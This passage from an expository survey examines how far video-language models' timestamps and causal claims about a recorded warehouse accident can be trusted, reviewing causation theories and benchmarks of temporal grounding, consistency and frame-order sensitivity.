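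Under the theorem, data from a lower level almost always leave some higher-level questions open, but not necessarily all of them. Partial knowledge of a structural model, such as which variables can affect which, may be enough to answer a particular question. For an overseer, this means that a causal claim based only on timestamps or passive footage, however much there is, relies on an assumption that someone should state.

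### Which event is the cause, and which the condition?

If the shelf was dry, the brush and the release both pass the but-for test, so the test doesn't separate the cause from the enabling condition. Halpern's definition doesn't either, because it counts two events as causes when an effect needs both. Lewis declined to make this distinction, and called the ways people pick out one cause from many "principles of invidious discrimination".

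Halpern and Pearl can treat something as a mere condition by leaving it in the background instead of including it among the model's variables. Their definition then can't count it as a cause. They treat oxygen this way in a forest fire, but note that someone studying fires on Mount Everest might want to include it as a variable. Similarly, if an investigator treats the loose strap as given, it can't be a cause of the fall, but only because of the investigator's choice. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that such choices can make judgments about actual causes partly subjective, without making causation itself completely subjective.

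Psychologists have proposed ways to distinguish causing from enabling and preventing. In *Representing Causation*, Wolff (2007) distinguishes them by the tendency of the affected object, the force that something else exerts on it, and the result. In causing, the object does not tend towards the result, but an opposing force brings it about. In enabling, the object already tends towards the result, and the outside force acts in the same direction. In preventing, the object tends towards a result, and the outside force stops that result from happening.

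On the dry shelf, the box tends to stay in place and the shock from the forklift's brush overcomes that tendency, so the brush causes the fall. If the box is already creeping over oil, the shock acts in the same direction as the box's tendency and helps it over the edge, so the same brush counts as enabling the fall. Unbuckling the strap is harder to classify because the worker exerts no force on the box but removes a force that was preventing the fall.

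Wolff offers his theory to explain how people can infer a cause from a single observation, as the warehouse overseer must. In Wolff's experiments, people classified animations in which a physics simulator computed the motion from forces he had chosen, so he knew the forces. The overseer doesn't know whether the box tended to stay or to slide, which is the difference between the dry shelf and the oily one.

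Cheng and Novick (1991) draw the line by comparing the event with other events, often the normal run of things. The context of a question implies a set of comparison events, which they call the focal set. A cause is a factor whose presence changes the probability of the effect within that set:

ΔP = P(effect with the factor) − P(effect without it)

An enabling condition is necessary for the effect but is present in every case being compared, so it doesn't explain why the effect happened in one case and not another. Suppose straps in this aisle are always loose during loading, and forklifts rarely brush the racks. Compared with other loading shifts, the brush is the cause and the loose strap is an enabling condition. In another warehouse, forklifts brush the racks on every shift, but the straps are nearly always fastened. There the loose strap is the cause and the brush is the enabling condition,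 even if the box, the shelf and the brush are exactly the same.

These accounts make competing predictions. Wolff and Song (2003), in *Models of causation and the semantics of causal verbs*, point out that focal-set theories make causing more similar to both enabling and preventing than those two are to each other, and they contrast this with a prediction based on forces. What an overseer should ask a video-language model that calls the strap an enabling condition depends on the account. On Wolff's account, the overseer should ask for evidence about the forces on the box. On Cheng and Novick's, the overseer should ask what comparison the model is making, such as "compared with other loading shifts", and could then use records of those shifts to check whether the label fits. The timestamps from this recording provide neither the evidence about forces nor the comparison.

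### Contact, physics and repeated trials

People still establish causes every day, and an accident investigator would rightly object to an overseer who rejected all causal claims. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes causal inference as requiring assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. In many cases, these extra assumptions are easy to defend.

Suppose a second camera shows the forklift's fork pressing against the box, and the box moving off the shelf at the speed of the fork. Most overseers would accept that the forklift pushed it off, and they would usually be right. Muentener and Carey (2010) hold that causes can't be seen and that the mind has to supply them. Here the mind assumes that no hidden force was about to move the box and that it would otherwise have stayed still, which is reasonable for an ordinary box on an ordinary shelf.

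In the original recording, the forklift touches the rack and not the box, so the overseer must also assume that the shock reached the shelf and was strong enough. Contact is not necessary for causation either, at least on theories like Lewis's, which require only dependence and no physical connection (Wolff et al., 2010). On such theories, the worker who releases the strap can cause the box to fall without touching it.

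Bareinboim and colleagues note that where scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian mechanics, they can compute or simulate the answer to any causal question, which is why simulators can serve as a source of counterfactuals. Timestamps become useful when combined with this kind of knowledge. The strap went slack at 0:08 and the box fell at 0:15, so if the box had seven centimetres to go, sliding explains the fall only if the box moved at about one centimetre per second. If an inspector measures the oil and finds that a box creeps over it at one centimetre per minute, the slide would have taken seven minutes, and the overseer can reject it as the explanation. The timestamps supply only the seven-second interval, and the conclusion also depends on the law of motion and the assumption that the inspector's measurements describe the shelf as it was at 0:08.

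Repeated trials can show cause with less knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose staff set up 200 similar boxes with the straps off and toss a coin to decide which racks a forklift will brush. Of the 100 boxes on brushed racks, 90 fall, compared with 10 of the 100 on the other racks. The coin replaces whatever normally decides which racks forklifts touch, so badly stacked boxes should not end up mainly in one group. If we ignore chance variation, the trial shows that brushing a rack with a forklift makes boxes fall in this warehouse.

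We can also infer a good deal about a single box from the trials. Only 10% of boxes fall without a brush, so at most 10% would fall whether brushed or not. Since 90% fall with a brush, at least 80% fall with it and would have stayed up without it. Among boxes that fall after a brush, at least 80/90, or 89%, needed the brush to fall. The same calculation for the patient who took the treatment and died gives a range from 0 to 100%, because half the patients recover with the treatment and half without it. How useful trials are for settling a counterfactual therefore depends on how strong the effect is.

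To apply the 89% to the box in the video, the overseer must assume that the box was typical of the group tested and was not already about to fall when the forklift brushed the rack. An oil stain on the shelf would be a good reason to doubt that.

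## How accurate and consistent models' timestamps are

An overseer who uses timestamps to order two events, or to rule out a slow slide because only seven seconds passed, needs those timestamps to be right. Researchers test models on temporal grounding to find out how often the models' timestamps are right.

Many published scores come from Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights, three collections of videos with sentences that describe events in them. For Charades-STA, crowd workers filmed themselves acting out short scripts of everyday activities. ActivityNet Captions uses YouTube videos, with longer sentences that often describe several actions. *TimeLens* tests models on corrected versions of all three collections. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which a model's segment had a tIoU above 0.5 and above 0.7. Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 are commercial models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B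 and TimeLens-8B are small open models, and the researchers trained TimeLens-8B for this task.

| Model | Charades, 0.5 | Charades, 0.7 | ActivityNet, 0.5 | ActivityNet, 0.7 | QVHighlights, 0.5 | QVHighlights, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 61.1 | 34.0 | 64.2 | 47.1 | 75.9 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 | 42.0 | 22.0 | 44.9 | 30.4 | 60.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.8 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 15.2 |
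| TimeLens-8B | 63.0 | 35.2 | 58.4 | 40.6 | 71.6 | 55.5 |

These results date from December 2025, and newer models in the same families have come out since. On the Charades videos, even the best model in the table scores below 0.7 about two times in three. Scores would have to be above 0.75 to guarantee the order of the brush and the fall in the warehouse, which are one second apart.

A claim about order also needs an accurate segment for each of the two events. If a model that passes the 0.5 threshold on 61% of sentences made independent errors on the two events, it would pass for both only about 37% of the time.

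### Guessing the time from the sentence

A model can also score well without using the video. In *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (2020), Otani, Nakashima and colleagues found that events in the original collections tend to happen at predictable times. In Charades-STA, people mostly "open" things at the start of a video and "leave" at the end. The researchers wrote a program that read only the first verb of each sentence and picked a likely time for that verb. On Charades-STA, it beat several neural networks that received the video. On ActivityNet Captions, a network that read the whole sentence but received no video came close to the best published score.

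They also cut the test videos into short pieces and shuffled them, so events no longer happened at the labelled times. A model that uses the video to locate events should then do much worse. 2D-TAN, the leading model on ActivityNet Captions at the time, scored almost the same as before, and 67.9% of its predictions on that dataset did not change.

Otani and colleagues then asked five new people to mark each of about 2,300 events. A randomly chosen person's segment had a tIoU above 0.5 with the original label for 42.8% of the Charades-STA sentences and 35.4% of the ActivityNet ones. The better of two leading models scored 51.7% and 44.8%. The models had learned from each collection's training data where its labels usually fall, and the new annotators had not. The models probably scored higher for this reason, not because they understood the videos better. The low human scores also suggest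 that many labels were wrong, or marked only one of several reasonable segments.

### Faulty labels

For *TimeLens*, annotators reviewed the labels of all three collections. They watched each video without seeing the old segment, looked for errors from a fixed list and corrected what they found. A different annotator then checked the result. In Charades-STA, 34.9% of the samples had inaccurate segments, and 20.6% broke the rule that no two sentences about a video may describe the same event. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026) reports that the TimeLens team rewrote 66.3% of the annotations in Charades-STA and 69.7% in ActivityNet Captions.

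The corrections changed which models looked best. Gemini-2.5-Pro did poorly on the original benchmarks, and some open models scored much higher, but they fell far behind it on the corrected ones. The open models may have learned the flaws along with the task, since *TimeLens* found even more errors in the data developers use for training. An overseer should therefore not use scores on the original benchmarks, even to decide which of two models to trust.

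The corrected benchmarks are still easier in some ways than an overseer's task. Their videos average 29 seconds in Charades and 135 seconds in ActivityNet, much shorter than a recording of a whole shift. Every sentence describes an event that happens in the video and matches only one part of it. The benchmarks therefore don't test whether a model would name a segment for an event that never happened, or cite the wrong contact if the forklift touched the rack twice.

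### A right answer with the wrong segment

In these tests, the sentence tells the model what to look for. An overseer more often receives an answer to a question, with a segment offered in support, and some benchmarks score the two together. NExT-GQA (Junbin Xiao and colleagues, 2024) asks why or how something happened, or what happened before, after or at the same time as something else. It has 10,531 marked segments for 8,911 questions, according to *Cross-modal Causal Relation Alignment for Video Question Grounding* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The segments last about 7 seconds on average, in videos of about 40 seconds.

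In the joint score, an answer counts only if it is correct and at least half of the model's segment lies within the marked one. Suppose the question is why a worker jumped back, and the marked segment shows a box falling at 0:15–0:16. A model that answers correctly and cites 0:14.5–0:16 passes, because one of its 1.5 seconds shows the fall. If it cites 0:00–0:16, it fails. A correct answer that cites any half-second of the fall would also pass. The score therefore rejects segments that would waste the overseer's time on mostly irrelevant footage, but it doesn't require a segment to show the whole event.

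In early results, the larger version of NG+, a method from the paper that introduced the benchmark, answered 70.8% of the questions correctly, but its joint score was only 17.5%. About three in four of its correct answers came with a segment that was mostly other footage. The task was hard because the training data contained questions and answers but no marked segments.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What You Ask is What You Ground*, found that NG+ returned nearly the same segment whatever the question. Its segments for different questions about the same video had an average tIoU of 0.86, compared with 0.21 for the marked segments. The researchers attribute this to such methods processing the frames before the question has any influence on them. Their own system, GroundFormer, brings in the question earlier, which lowers the overlap to 0.28. In August 2026, they reported a joint score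 of 21.5% for it, with 61.7% of answers correct.

GroundFormer's segments vary with the question, but often not in the way the marked segments do. Across pairs of questions, the overlap between its segments has a correlation of only 0.12 with the overlap between the marked segments. Its joint score is 17.3% on questions about what happened before or after something else.

The gap also appears beyond methods that train without marked segments. Huang and colleagues tested several video-language models on NExT-GQA without training them for it. VideoChat-R1.5 answered 77.9% of the questions correctly but had a joint score of 9.1%. Their own model, EG-Reasoner, did best, with 78.7% correct and a joint score of 23.3%. If they used the same half-overlap rule, the gap is as wide in 2026 as it was in 2024.

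### Evidence in words and times

Huang and colleagues developed EG-Reasoner for their own benchmark, EG-VQA (June 2026), which requires a model to describe each piece of evidence and give its time. They also had three people answer a sample of 200 questions. The evidence scores below are F1 percentages. "Similarity" is a computed measure of how closely the model's description matches the reference.

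| | People | GPT-5.6 Luna | EG-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answers (%) | 56.7 | 32.1 | 26.9 |
| Evidence with tIoU of at least 0.3 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 48.0 |
| Evidence with tIoU of at least 0.7 | 43.5 | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Evidence with tIoU of at least 0.3 and similarity of at least 0.5 | 84.6 | 25.6 | 28.8 |
| Evidence with tIoU of at least 0.3 and similarity of at least 0.75 | 47.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

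The strict settings make models look worse than they are. People's score halves when the required temporal overlap (tIoU) rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so annotators evidently disagree about where events start and end. Their score also drops sharply when the required description similarity rises to 0.75, probably because a correct description in different words can fail. Even under the looser settings, though, people score 84.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna scores 25.6.

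Missing frames probably explain little of this difference. The models received 64 frames per video, or about one every three seconds for a video of average length, and the average piece of evidence lasts 34 seconds. Guessing from the question is not a large factor either. Without the video, EG-Reasoner's answer score, which gives half credit for partly correct answers, fell from 42.7% to 9.6%.

GPT-5.6 Luna gave fully correct answers to 40.4% of the counterfactual questions, 39.6% of the causal ones and only 21.0% of those about order and change. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers from text descriptions of each video's events, and other models and people then checked them. Nobody observed the alternative outcome in a counterfactual question, so its reference answer is a plausible inference from descriptions of events that did happen. The higher counterfactual score therefore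 doesn't show that the model is better at identifying what would have happened than what came first.

A model's answers can improve while it gets worse at locating the evidence for them. The researchers trained VideoChat-R1-7B on their questions with rewards for its answers but none for its evidence. Its answer score rose from 32.2% to 40.3%, while its average score for locating evidence fell from 27.0 to 22.1. EG-Reasoner, which started from a different model and was rewarded for evidence, improved at both.

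### Asking a model to confirm its own segment

An overseer who can't open a clip might ask the model whether it is sure. Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested how much such a question helps in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*. In one example, a girl is raking leaves in a backyard. If a model correctly places this at 0 to 20 seconds, they then ask it whether the girl is raking leaves between 0 and 20 seconds. To catch models that agree with everything, they also ask about slightly different events and sometimes ask whether the event is missing from the segment. Guessing would get about half the questions right.

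On videos from Charades-STA, most of the eight open models tested scored close to 50%. VTG-LLM, which its developers designed to name times, scored only 23.1%. GPT-4o scored 62.4% and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 65.8%. GPT-4o scored higher, at 71.3%, on questions about parts of an event, such as whether a girl was outside.

Jung and colleagues counted only cases in which the model's segment had a tIoU of at least 0.5 with the label, so when a model then denied that the event was in its segment, the denial was usually the mistake. For most of the open models, the reply was nearly worthless as a check. Because the researchers left out wrong segments, the results do not show how often a model would catch one. They also left out events shorter than five seconds, which would exclude all three warehouse events. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

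In another probe, the researchers moved the frames of an event to a different place in the video and asked for its segment again. Gemini 1.5 Flash found the event in its new place in 71.7% of the cases where it had been right before. GPT-4o did so in 32.8%, and none of the open models reached 38%. Video-LLaVA's segments before and after the move had an average tIoU of 0.8 with each other, so it mostly repeated the old time. Rewording the sentence that described the event hurt the results less. Like the networks of 2020, many of these models seem to have taken their times largely from the sentence.

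### Training models to be consistent

Developers usually teach a model to give timestamps by training it on sentences paired with the video segments they describe. Jung and colleagues found that this training made the model's segments more accurate but did not make its answers more consistent. Telling a model to reason step by step, or to describe the video first, helped some models and harmed others.

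A proposed method called verification tuning, or VTune, adds false statements for the model to correct. Some name the wrong event, such as eating dinner instead of cooking, and others give the wrong time, such as 0 to 10 seconds for an event that happens from 12.4 to 27.0 seconds.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Temporal Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models through Cross-Modal Attention Discriminability*, looked for the cause in the attention heads of TimeChat, one of the models from the earlier tests. Attention heads set how much each token draws on the others, and a small number in TimeChat's middle layers link the words for an event to the frames. The model's consistency score tended to be higher when these heads focused more on the event's true segment, with a correlation of 0.48. However, that score multiplies the tIoU of two answers, each measured against the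 true segment, so it depends on accuracy as well as consistency. A model that gives the same wrong segment twice scores zero if that segment doesn't overlap the true one.

Li and colleagues also shifted the attention of these heads towards the true segment, and report that mild shifts improved the results. A full-strength shift raised the share of attention on the true segment from 30% to 86%, but it raised the average tIoU for moved events only from 0.41 to 0.44, and lowered it for events in their original place from 0.66 to 0.63. Unfocused attention therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but probably not the main part.

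Their remedy, TCAS, adds a term to the training objective that makes these heads separate relevant moments from irrelevant ones more sharply, without using the true segments. The table shows how TimeChat did on the Charades videos after different kinds of training. The last two columns cover only the cases in which TimeChat's first segment was correct.

| Training | First segment correct (%) | Correct again after the event moved (%) | Right about its own segment (%) |
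|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.5 | 18.5 | 45.9 |
| Ordinary | 55.8 | 18.9 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary with TCAS | 66.2 | 51.1 | 56.3 |
| VTune | 76.2 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| VTune with TCAS | 83.3 | 47.4 | 63.5 |

Ordinary training nearly doubled the number of correct segments but made the model worse at confirming them. Adding TCAS made a large difference to ordinary training but much less to VTune, where the share for moved events barely changed. Even with both VTune and TCAS, the model was wrong about its own correct segments more than a third of the time.

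### What the overseer can conclude

Suppose a model cites 0:12–0:14 as the time a forklift touched a rack. If the overseer opens the clip and sees the contact, that is good evidence that it happened, however badly the model does on benchmarks. If the clip shows an empty aisle, the forklift may still have touched the rack at another time, but the citation doesn't support the claim. With a less accurate model, the overseer will open more clips that don't show what the model described.

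An overseer who reads only text can't make this check. The best substitute is the model's measured accuracy on similar videos that have correct labels and events of similar length. A confirmation from the same model should add little confidence unless tests have shown that the model can reject its own wrong segments.

Suppose the overseer asks what touched the rack, and the model correctly answers "a forklift" but cites 0:02–0:04, when the aisle was empty. Those two seconds can't have been its evidence. The model may have used other frames, or it may have guessed, since forklifts are the most likely thing to hit a rack in a warehouse. The overseer should treat this as an answer with no citation, which may be true but needs other evidence.

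A correct segment doesn't prove that the model used it to reach its answer. The model could have guessed "a forklift" and then searched for a moment with a forklift in it. VideoChat-R1-7B's answers improved in training while its evidence got worse, which suggests that answers and evidence can come from largely separate processes. To test whether an answer depended on the segment, someone would have to alter the segment and ask the question again.

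## Tests with reversed, shuffled and rearranged video

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on the order of events by reordering a video's frames and asking the question again. If the warehouse recording plays backwards, the box rises from the floor to the shelf, then the forklift touches the rack, then a worker fastens the strap. A model that still reports that the worker released the strap, the forklift brushed the rack and the box fell, in that order, did not get the order from the frames as shown.

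Reversing a clip keeps neighbouring frames together, so movement stays smooth. Shuffling puts the frames in random order, which breaks up the movement. Researchers also rearrange whole events, or join clips from unrelated videos so that no order is more likely than another. They also pair videos that contain the same frames in opposite orders and need different answers, such as a worker releasing a strap and a worker fastening one. A model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about at least one.

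A model's answer may stay the same for several reasons. Suppose a model receives the warehouse frames shuffled and still answers that the box was on the shelf before it was on the floor. It may have ignored the order of the frames, or it may have inferred the real order, since boxes don't rise onto shelves by themselves. Other questions, such as "What fell?", don't depend on order at all. Sound can also show whether a clip is playing forward or backward, so *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) removed the audio from its forward and reversed clips.

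### Questions that don't need the order

Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, on eight popular benchmarks. Reversing or shuffling the frames lowered its scores only slightly or not at all. This much-cited result comes from one model. They also tested three small open models on a partly different set of eight benchmarks, where the effect varied widely. The table shows the percentage of questions that one of the three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered correctly on five of these benchmarks.

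| Benchmark | Normal order | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 81.5 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| VITATECS | 83.0 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| PerceptionTest | 68.8 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| TempCompass | 73.9 | 57.2 | 65.2 |
| TVBench | 54.7 | 33.7 | 42.3 |

The same model lost 21 points on TVBench and less than 2 on NExT-QA, so much of the apparent insensitivity to order comes from the questions. NExT-GQA takes its "why" and "before or after" questions from NExT-QA, yet a model can answer most of them with the video running backwards. To explain why a worker jumped back, it may need only one frame of the falling box and one of the jump, in either order. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell from the video that the brush came before the fall (claim 1).

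On TempCompass and TVBench, reversing a video lowers scores more than shuffling it. A model that follows a reversed clip will describe the reversed event, which counts as wrong under the original answer key. So part of the drop is evidence that the model detected the change.

TempCompass and TVBench are both meant to make order matter. TempCompass asks about actions, speed, direction, order and changes in objects, and some of its 410 videos have a reversed version with its own correct answers. TVBench has 2,205 questions in nine categories, written so that a model should not be able to answer them from a single frame or a shuffled video. But a benchmark's overall score can still combine very different questions. On TempCompass, Rahman found that shuffling lowered the scores of two families of small open models by 30 to 37 points on questions about order and about changes in objects, but by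 only about one point on questions about actions. With blank frames, the models still answered about half of the action questions correctly, compared with 29% from guessing.

Tests from 2026 show the same dependence on the question:

- *VIRA-Bench* (2026) uses videos of online tutoring, in which a tutor steps in, the student responds and the tutor follows up. Shuffling the pictures lowered accuracy on recognising this sequence by 16 to 30 points. One Gemini model fell from 56.4% to 32.8%.
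- In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling roughly halved the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B at counting brief events, from 21.4% to 11.0%. It made no real difference to questions about whether an event is visible.
- *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL did slightly better on one set of emotion videos with the frames shuffled.
- In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), 38 of 41 comparisons found no clear advantage for the true order. On 105 questions about simulated scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.1% with the frames in order and 40.0% with them shuffled.

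With only 105 questions, the 95% interval around the 37.1% runs from 27% to 47%, which is too wide to rule out a moderate advantage. Shuffling can also change which questions a model answers correctly without changing the total.

### Which way is the clip playing?

A more direct test is to ask the model whether a clip is running forwards or backwards. Researchers call the difference between the two directions the arrow of time. Smoke spreading and snow falling off a roof both look absurd in reverse.

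*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, built from an earlier experiment on human perception. In that experiment, ten people watched 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes, once in each direction. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips but only 9% of the forward ones, so people also tend to assume that a video is running forwards. For the benchmark, Matta and colleagues removed clips of back-and-forth movements, which look plausible either way, and kept 212 clips whose direction people usually recognise. Each is shown in both directions, making 424 videos.

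People judged 89.2% of these videos correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With no examples to learn from, GPT-4.1 got 60.1%, Gemini-2.5-Pro 59.9%, GPT-5 56.1% and GPT-4o 52.6%. Most of the open models were within a percentage point of guessing. Excluding back-and-forth movements raised the human score, but people still scored 77.6% with them included, far above any of the models.

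Missing frames don't explain the gap, since GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% at two frames per second and only 60.6% at thirty, which was every frame in the clip. More reasoning didn't help either. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 61.1%, the best result in any setting, with the lowest reasoning effort, and 58.7% with the highest. Many models favoured one answer. GPT-4o, for example, labelled 87% of the clips as forward. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

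Videos outside a laboratory nearly always run forwards, but assuming so is less helpful when both directions show an ordinary event. A strap coming undone looks like a strap being fastened when the video is reversed, and only the undoing supports claim 3, that the released strap made the fall possible. Xue and colleagues tested this with pairs of captions, one for the forward clip and one for the reversed clip, such as a person fitting a bulb into a lampshade and a person removing it. GPT-4o chose the right caption for a video 69.5% of the time and the right video for a caption 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on either task.

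### Where the direction gets lost

In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models lose information about a video's direction in time in the encoder that produces the visual tokens, in the adapter or in the language model. They trained a small classifier to judge direction from an encoder's output alone, then tested it on the same benchmark.

The classifier's score depended on how the encoder handled frames. It scored about 50%, no better than guessing, with encoders that process frames mostly one by one, including those of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Its score rose to 88.8%, close to the human score, with V-JEPA-H, which models change across frames. This may explain why Matta and colleagues saw no improvement when they trained two Qwen models on up to 5,000 labelled examples, since they left the encoders unchanged. *Latent Video Prediction for World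 Modeling* (2026) also found that reversing a video changed the output of V-JEPA 2 much more than that of VideoPrism.

A classifier using one version of the InternVideo2 encoder reached 81.1% accuracy, but the complete InternVideo2 model, which uses a later version of the encoder, scored 50.0%. Han and colleagues identified two causes. The first was that training the encoder to match video with text had made the direction harder to recover, since a classifier using the later version reached only 49.5%. The second was the model's adapter, a Q-Former, which condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of tokens. Even a model that combined this adapter with the better encoder stayed near 50%. A simpler adapter that merged neighbouring parts of the picture but kept all sixteen time steps separate raised the score to 95.1%.

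The final model combined an encoder that captures change, an adapter that preserves the time steps and training on reversed clips. It scored 98.1%, above the human score of 89.2%, although it had been trained on this task. It improved less on other tests, by up to 6.0 points on VITATECS questions about direction and by 1.3 points on TVBench. The low scores of ordinary models can therefore be improved, but learning to recognise a backwards clip seems to help only a little with other questions about time.

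Qwen2.5-VL-7B is at chance when spotting reversed clips, but its 21-point drop on TVBench shows that its answers depend on order in some clips. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can report that a wall turned from blue to pink by detecting which colour came first, but to spot a reversed clip it needs information about which order is natural.

### Rewarding a different answer to the reversed video

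Xue and colleagues tried to make models use order by changing their training. In their method, ArrowRL, a model writes eight answers to a question about a video. It also answers the same question about the reversed video. Each of the eight answers then receives a reward:

reward = similarity to the reference answer + α × (1 − similarity to the answer for the reversed video)

Suppose the reference answer is "a worker releases a strap", and the model describes the reversed clip as "a worker fastens a strap". The answer "a worker handles a strap" fits both directions, so it scores lower on the second term than "a worker undoes a strap". Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The weight α is normally 0.5, but it drops to zero when the answer for the reversed video is close to the reference, because the question then probably doesn't depend on direction.

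The researchers tested the method on three open models with about seven billion parameters each. On AoTBench, their own set of order-sensitive tasks, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 56.2% to 60.7%. Training without the reverse term gave 55.6%, and ordinary training on the same data gave 57.4%, so the reverse term seems to matter. On TVBench, the gain was 1.5 points.

The largest improvement was Qwen2-VL-7B's rise from 51.6% to 72.6% at telling which of two segments was playing backwards. The researchers didn't apply the reverse term to training questions of that type, so practice on the task probably explains most of the gain. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same practice and rose only from 51.6% to 54.8%.

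### When events happen in an unusual order

Many sequences follow a routine, and a model that has learned the routine can list the steps in their usual order without using the order in the video. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, tested for this on instructional videos with three to six steps. In one, a person arranges stones and pine needles, lights the needles, and is left with ashes. The researchers asked models to put descriptions of the steps in the order shown, then rearranged the steps in the video and asked again.

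On one of the two collections, GPT-4o gave the full correct order for 40.8% of the original videos and 2.1% of the rearranged ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 37.6% to 1.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 32.6% to 2.6%. Ahn and colleagues also looked at the videos that each model ordered correctly before the rearrangement and wrongly after it. GPT-4o gave the same order both times for 80% of these videos, Claude for 86% and Gemini for 93%.

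The VECTOR benchmark uses videos made by joining clips of unrelated actions, such as swimming and eating spaghetti, so that models can't guess the order from familiar routines. The models have to name every action in order.

| | Four actions, all in order (%) | Eight actions, all in order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 23.0 | 0.3 |

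When order didn't count, LLaVA-OneVision-7B named about 80% of the actions in both cases, so its main difficulty was the order. GPT-4o could evidently follow the order of four events, so its near-total failure on the rearranged instructional videos looks more like reliance on the usual routine over the frames than an inability to detect order. But the actions in the joined clips are also easier to tell apart than the steps of one task, because they are simple and distinct, with sharp cuts between them.

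Ahn and colleagues also trained an open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on detailed descriptions of successive events and had it describe each video before answering. Its score rose from 23.0% to 41.7% on four actions, but only to 4.3% on eight. All the models here date from 2024 or earlier.

Rahman found a similar bias towards the expected order in newer open models. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 79% of questions correctly on a set of TempCompass clips and 56% on the same clips played in reverse. Three quarters of its errors on the reversed clips matched the correct answer for the forward version, about twice the share he would expect from random errors. For example, such models answer that a building is going up when they are shown a construction time-lapse in reverse.

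This makes the model least reliable where a claim about order would be most informative to an overseer. Incident reviews often concern a departure from routine, such as a mechanic who reached into the machine before cutting the power. A model that reports the usual order will get that incident wrong, even though it will be right about most recordings.

### Reversed frames with forward position codes

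Even when a model does use the order of a video, it may get that order from the frames or from the position codes that number their tokens. In a normal video, the frames and the codes agree, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them the model used. Rahman made them disagree, using a technique from earlier work and adding a way to score the results:

1. He asks a question about a clip with its frames in normal order.
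2. He reverses the frames and numbers them afresh, so that the model receives a consistent backwards video.
3. He shows the same reversed frames, but each keeps the position code from its original place. The frames now run backwards while the codes run forwards.
4. He compares each answer with the correct answer for the forward event and with the correct answer for the reversed event.

Step 4 requires questions whose answers change in a known way when the video is reversed. For example, if the scene changes from a kitchen to a garden, the correct answer for the reversed video is "from a garden to a kitchen". Without a separate answer key for the reversed video, a researcher could not tell whether a model was following the reversed frames or making errors because the input was unusual.

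The table gives results for two open models with about eight billion parameters each, on two types of TVBench question. Random guessing would score 50% on the scene-change questions and 25% on the direction-of-movement questions.

| | Consistent backwards video: reversed answer (%) | Conflict: reversed answer (%) | Conflict: forward answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, scene changes | 77 | 69 | 32 |
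| Molmo2, scene changes | 78 | 15 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL, movement | 79 | 65 | 5 |
| Molmo2, movement | 60 | 8 | 67 |

The first column shows that both models can follow a backwards video. When the codes disagree with the frames, Qwen3-VL mostly still reports the reversed event, while Molmo2 switches to the forward event, although only the codes changed. The four-billion-parameter versions of both models behave the same way.

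This difference does not show up in standard scores. On TempCompass, both families gain a little over 20 percentage points in accuracy from seeing the full video instead of a single frame. On its questions about how an object changes, the two eight-billion-parameter models both score 97.2%. With reversed frames and forward codes, Molmo2 still gives the forward answer 96.5% of the time, while Qwen3-VL gives it only 54.9% of the time. With forward frames and reversed codes, Molmo2 gives the forward answer 36.8% of the time and Qwen3-VL 89.6%.

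Models with equal scores can therefore fail in opposite ways. Suppose a system searches the warehouse recording and loads the fall at 0:15 first, then the brush at 0:12. If the position codes follow the recording's timestamps, a model like Molmo2 would probably put the brush first, while one like Qwen3-VL might put the fall first. If the frames arrive in the right order but a software fault reverses the codes, Molmo2 is the one likely to be wrong. In either case, the overseer would read a confident sentence about which event came first and could not tell from the benchmark scores which model to trust.

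Rahman warns that the conflict is artificial and that the test doesn't measure how often models fail in normal use. He tested only open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, on short videos. Setting the codes requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't run this test on a closed commercial model.

### Surprise at reversed causes

Reversing a video also puts effects before their causes, so researchers have used it to test models for causal understanding. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open video generators, models that produce video from a text description and learn by removing noise from real videos. The researchers added the same noise to a clip and to its reversed version, then measured how well each generator removed it from the two versions. They treated a larger error as greater surprise.

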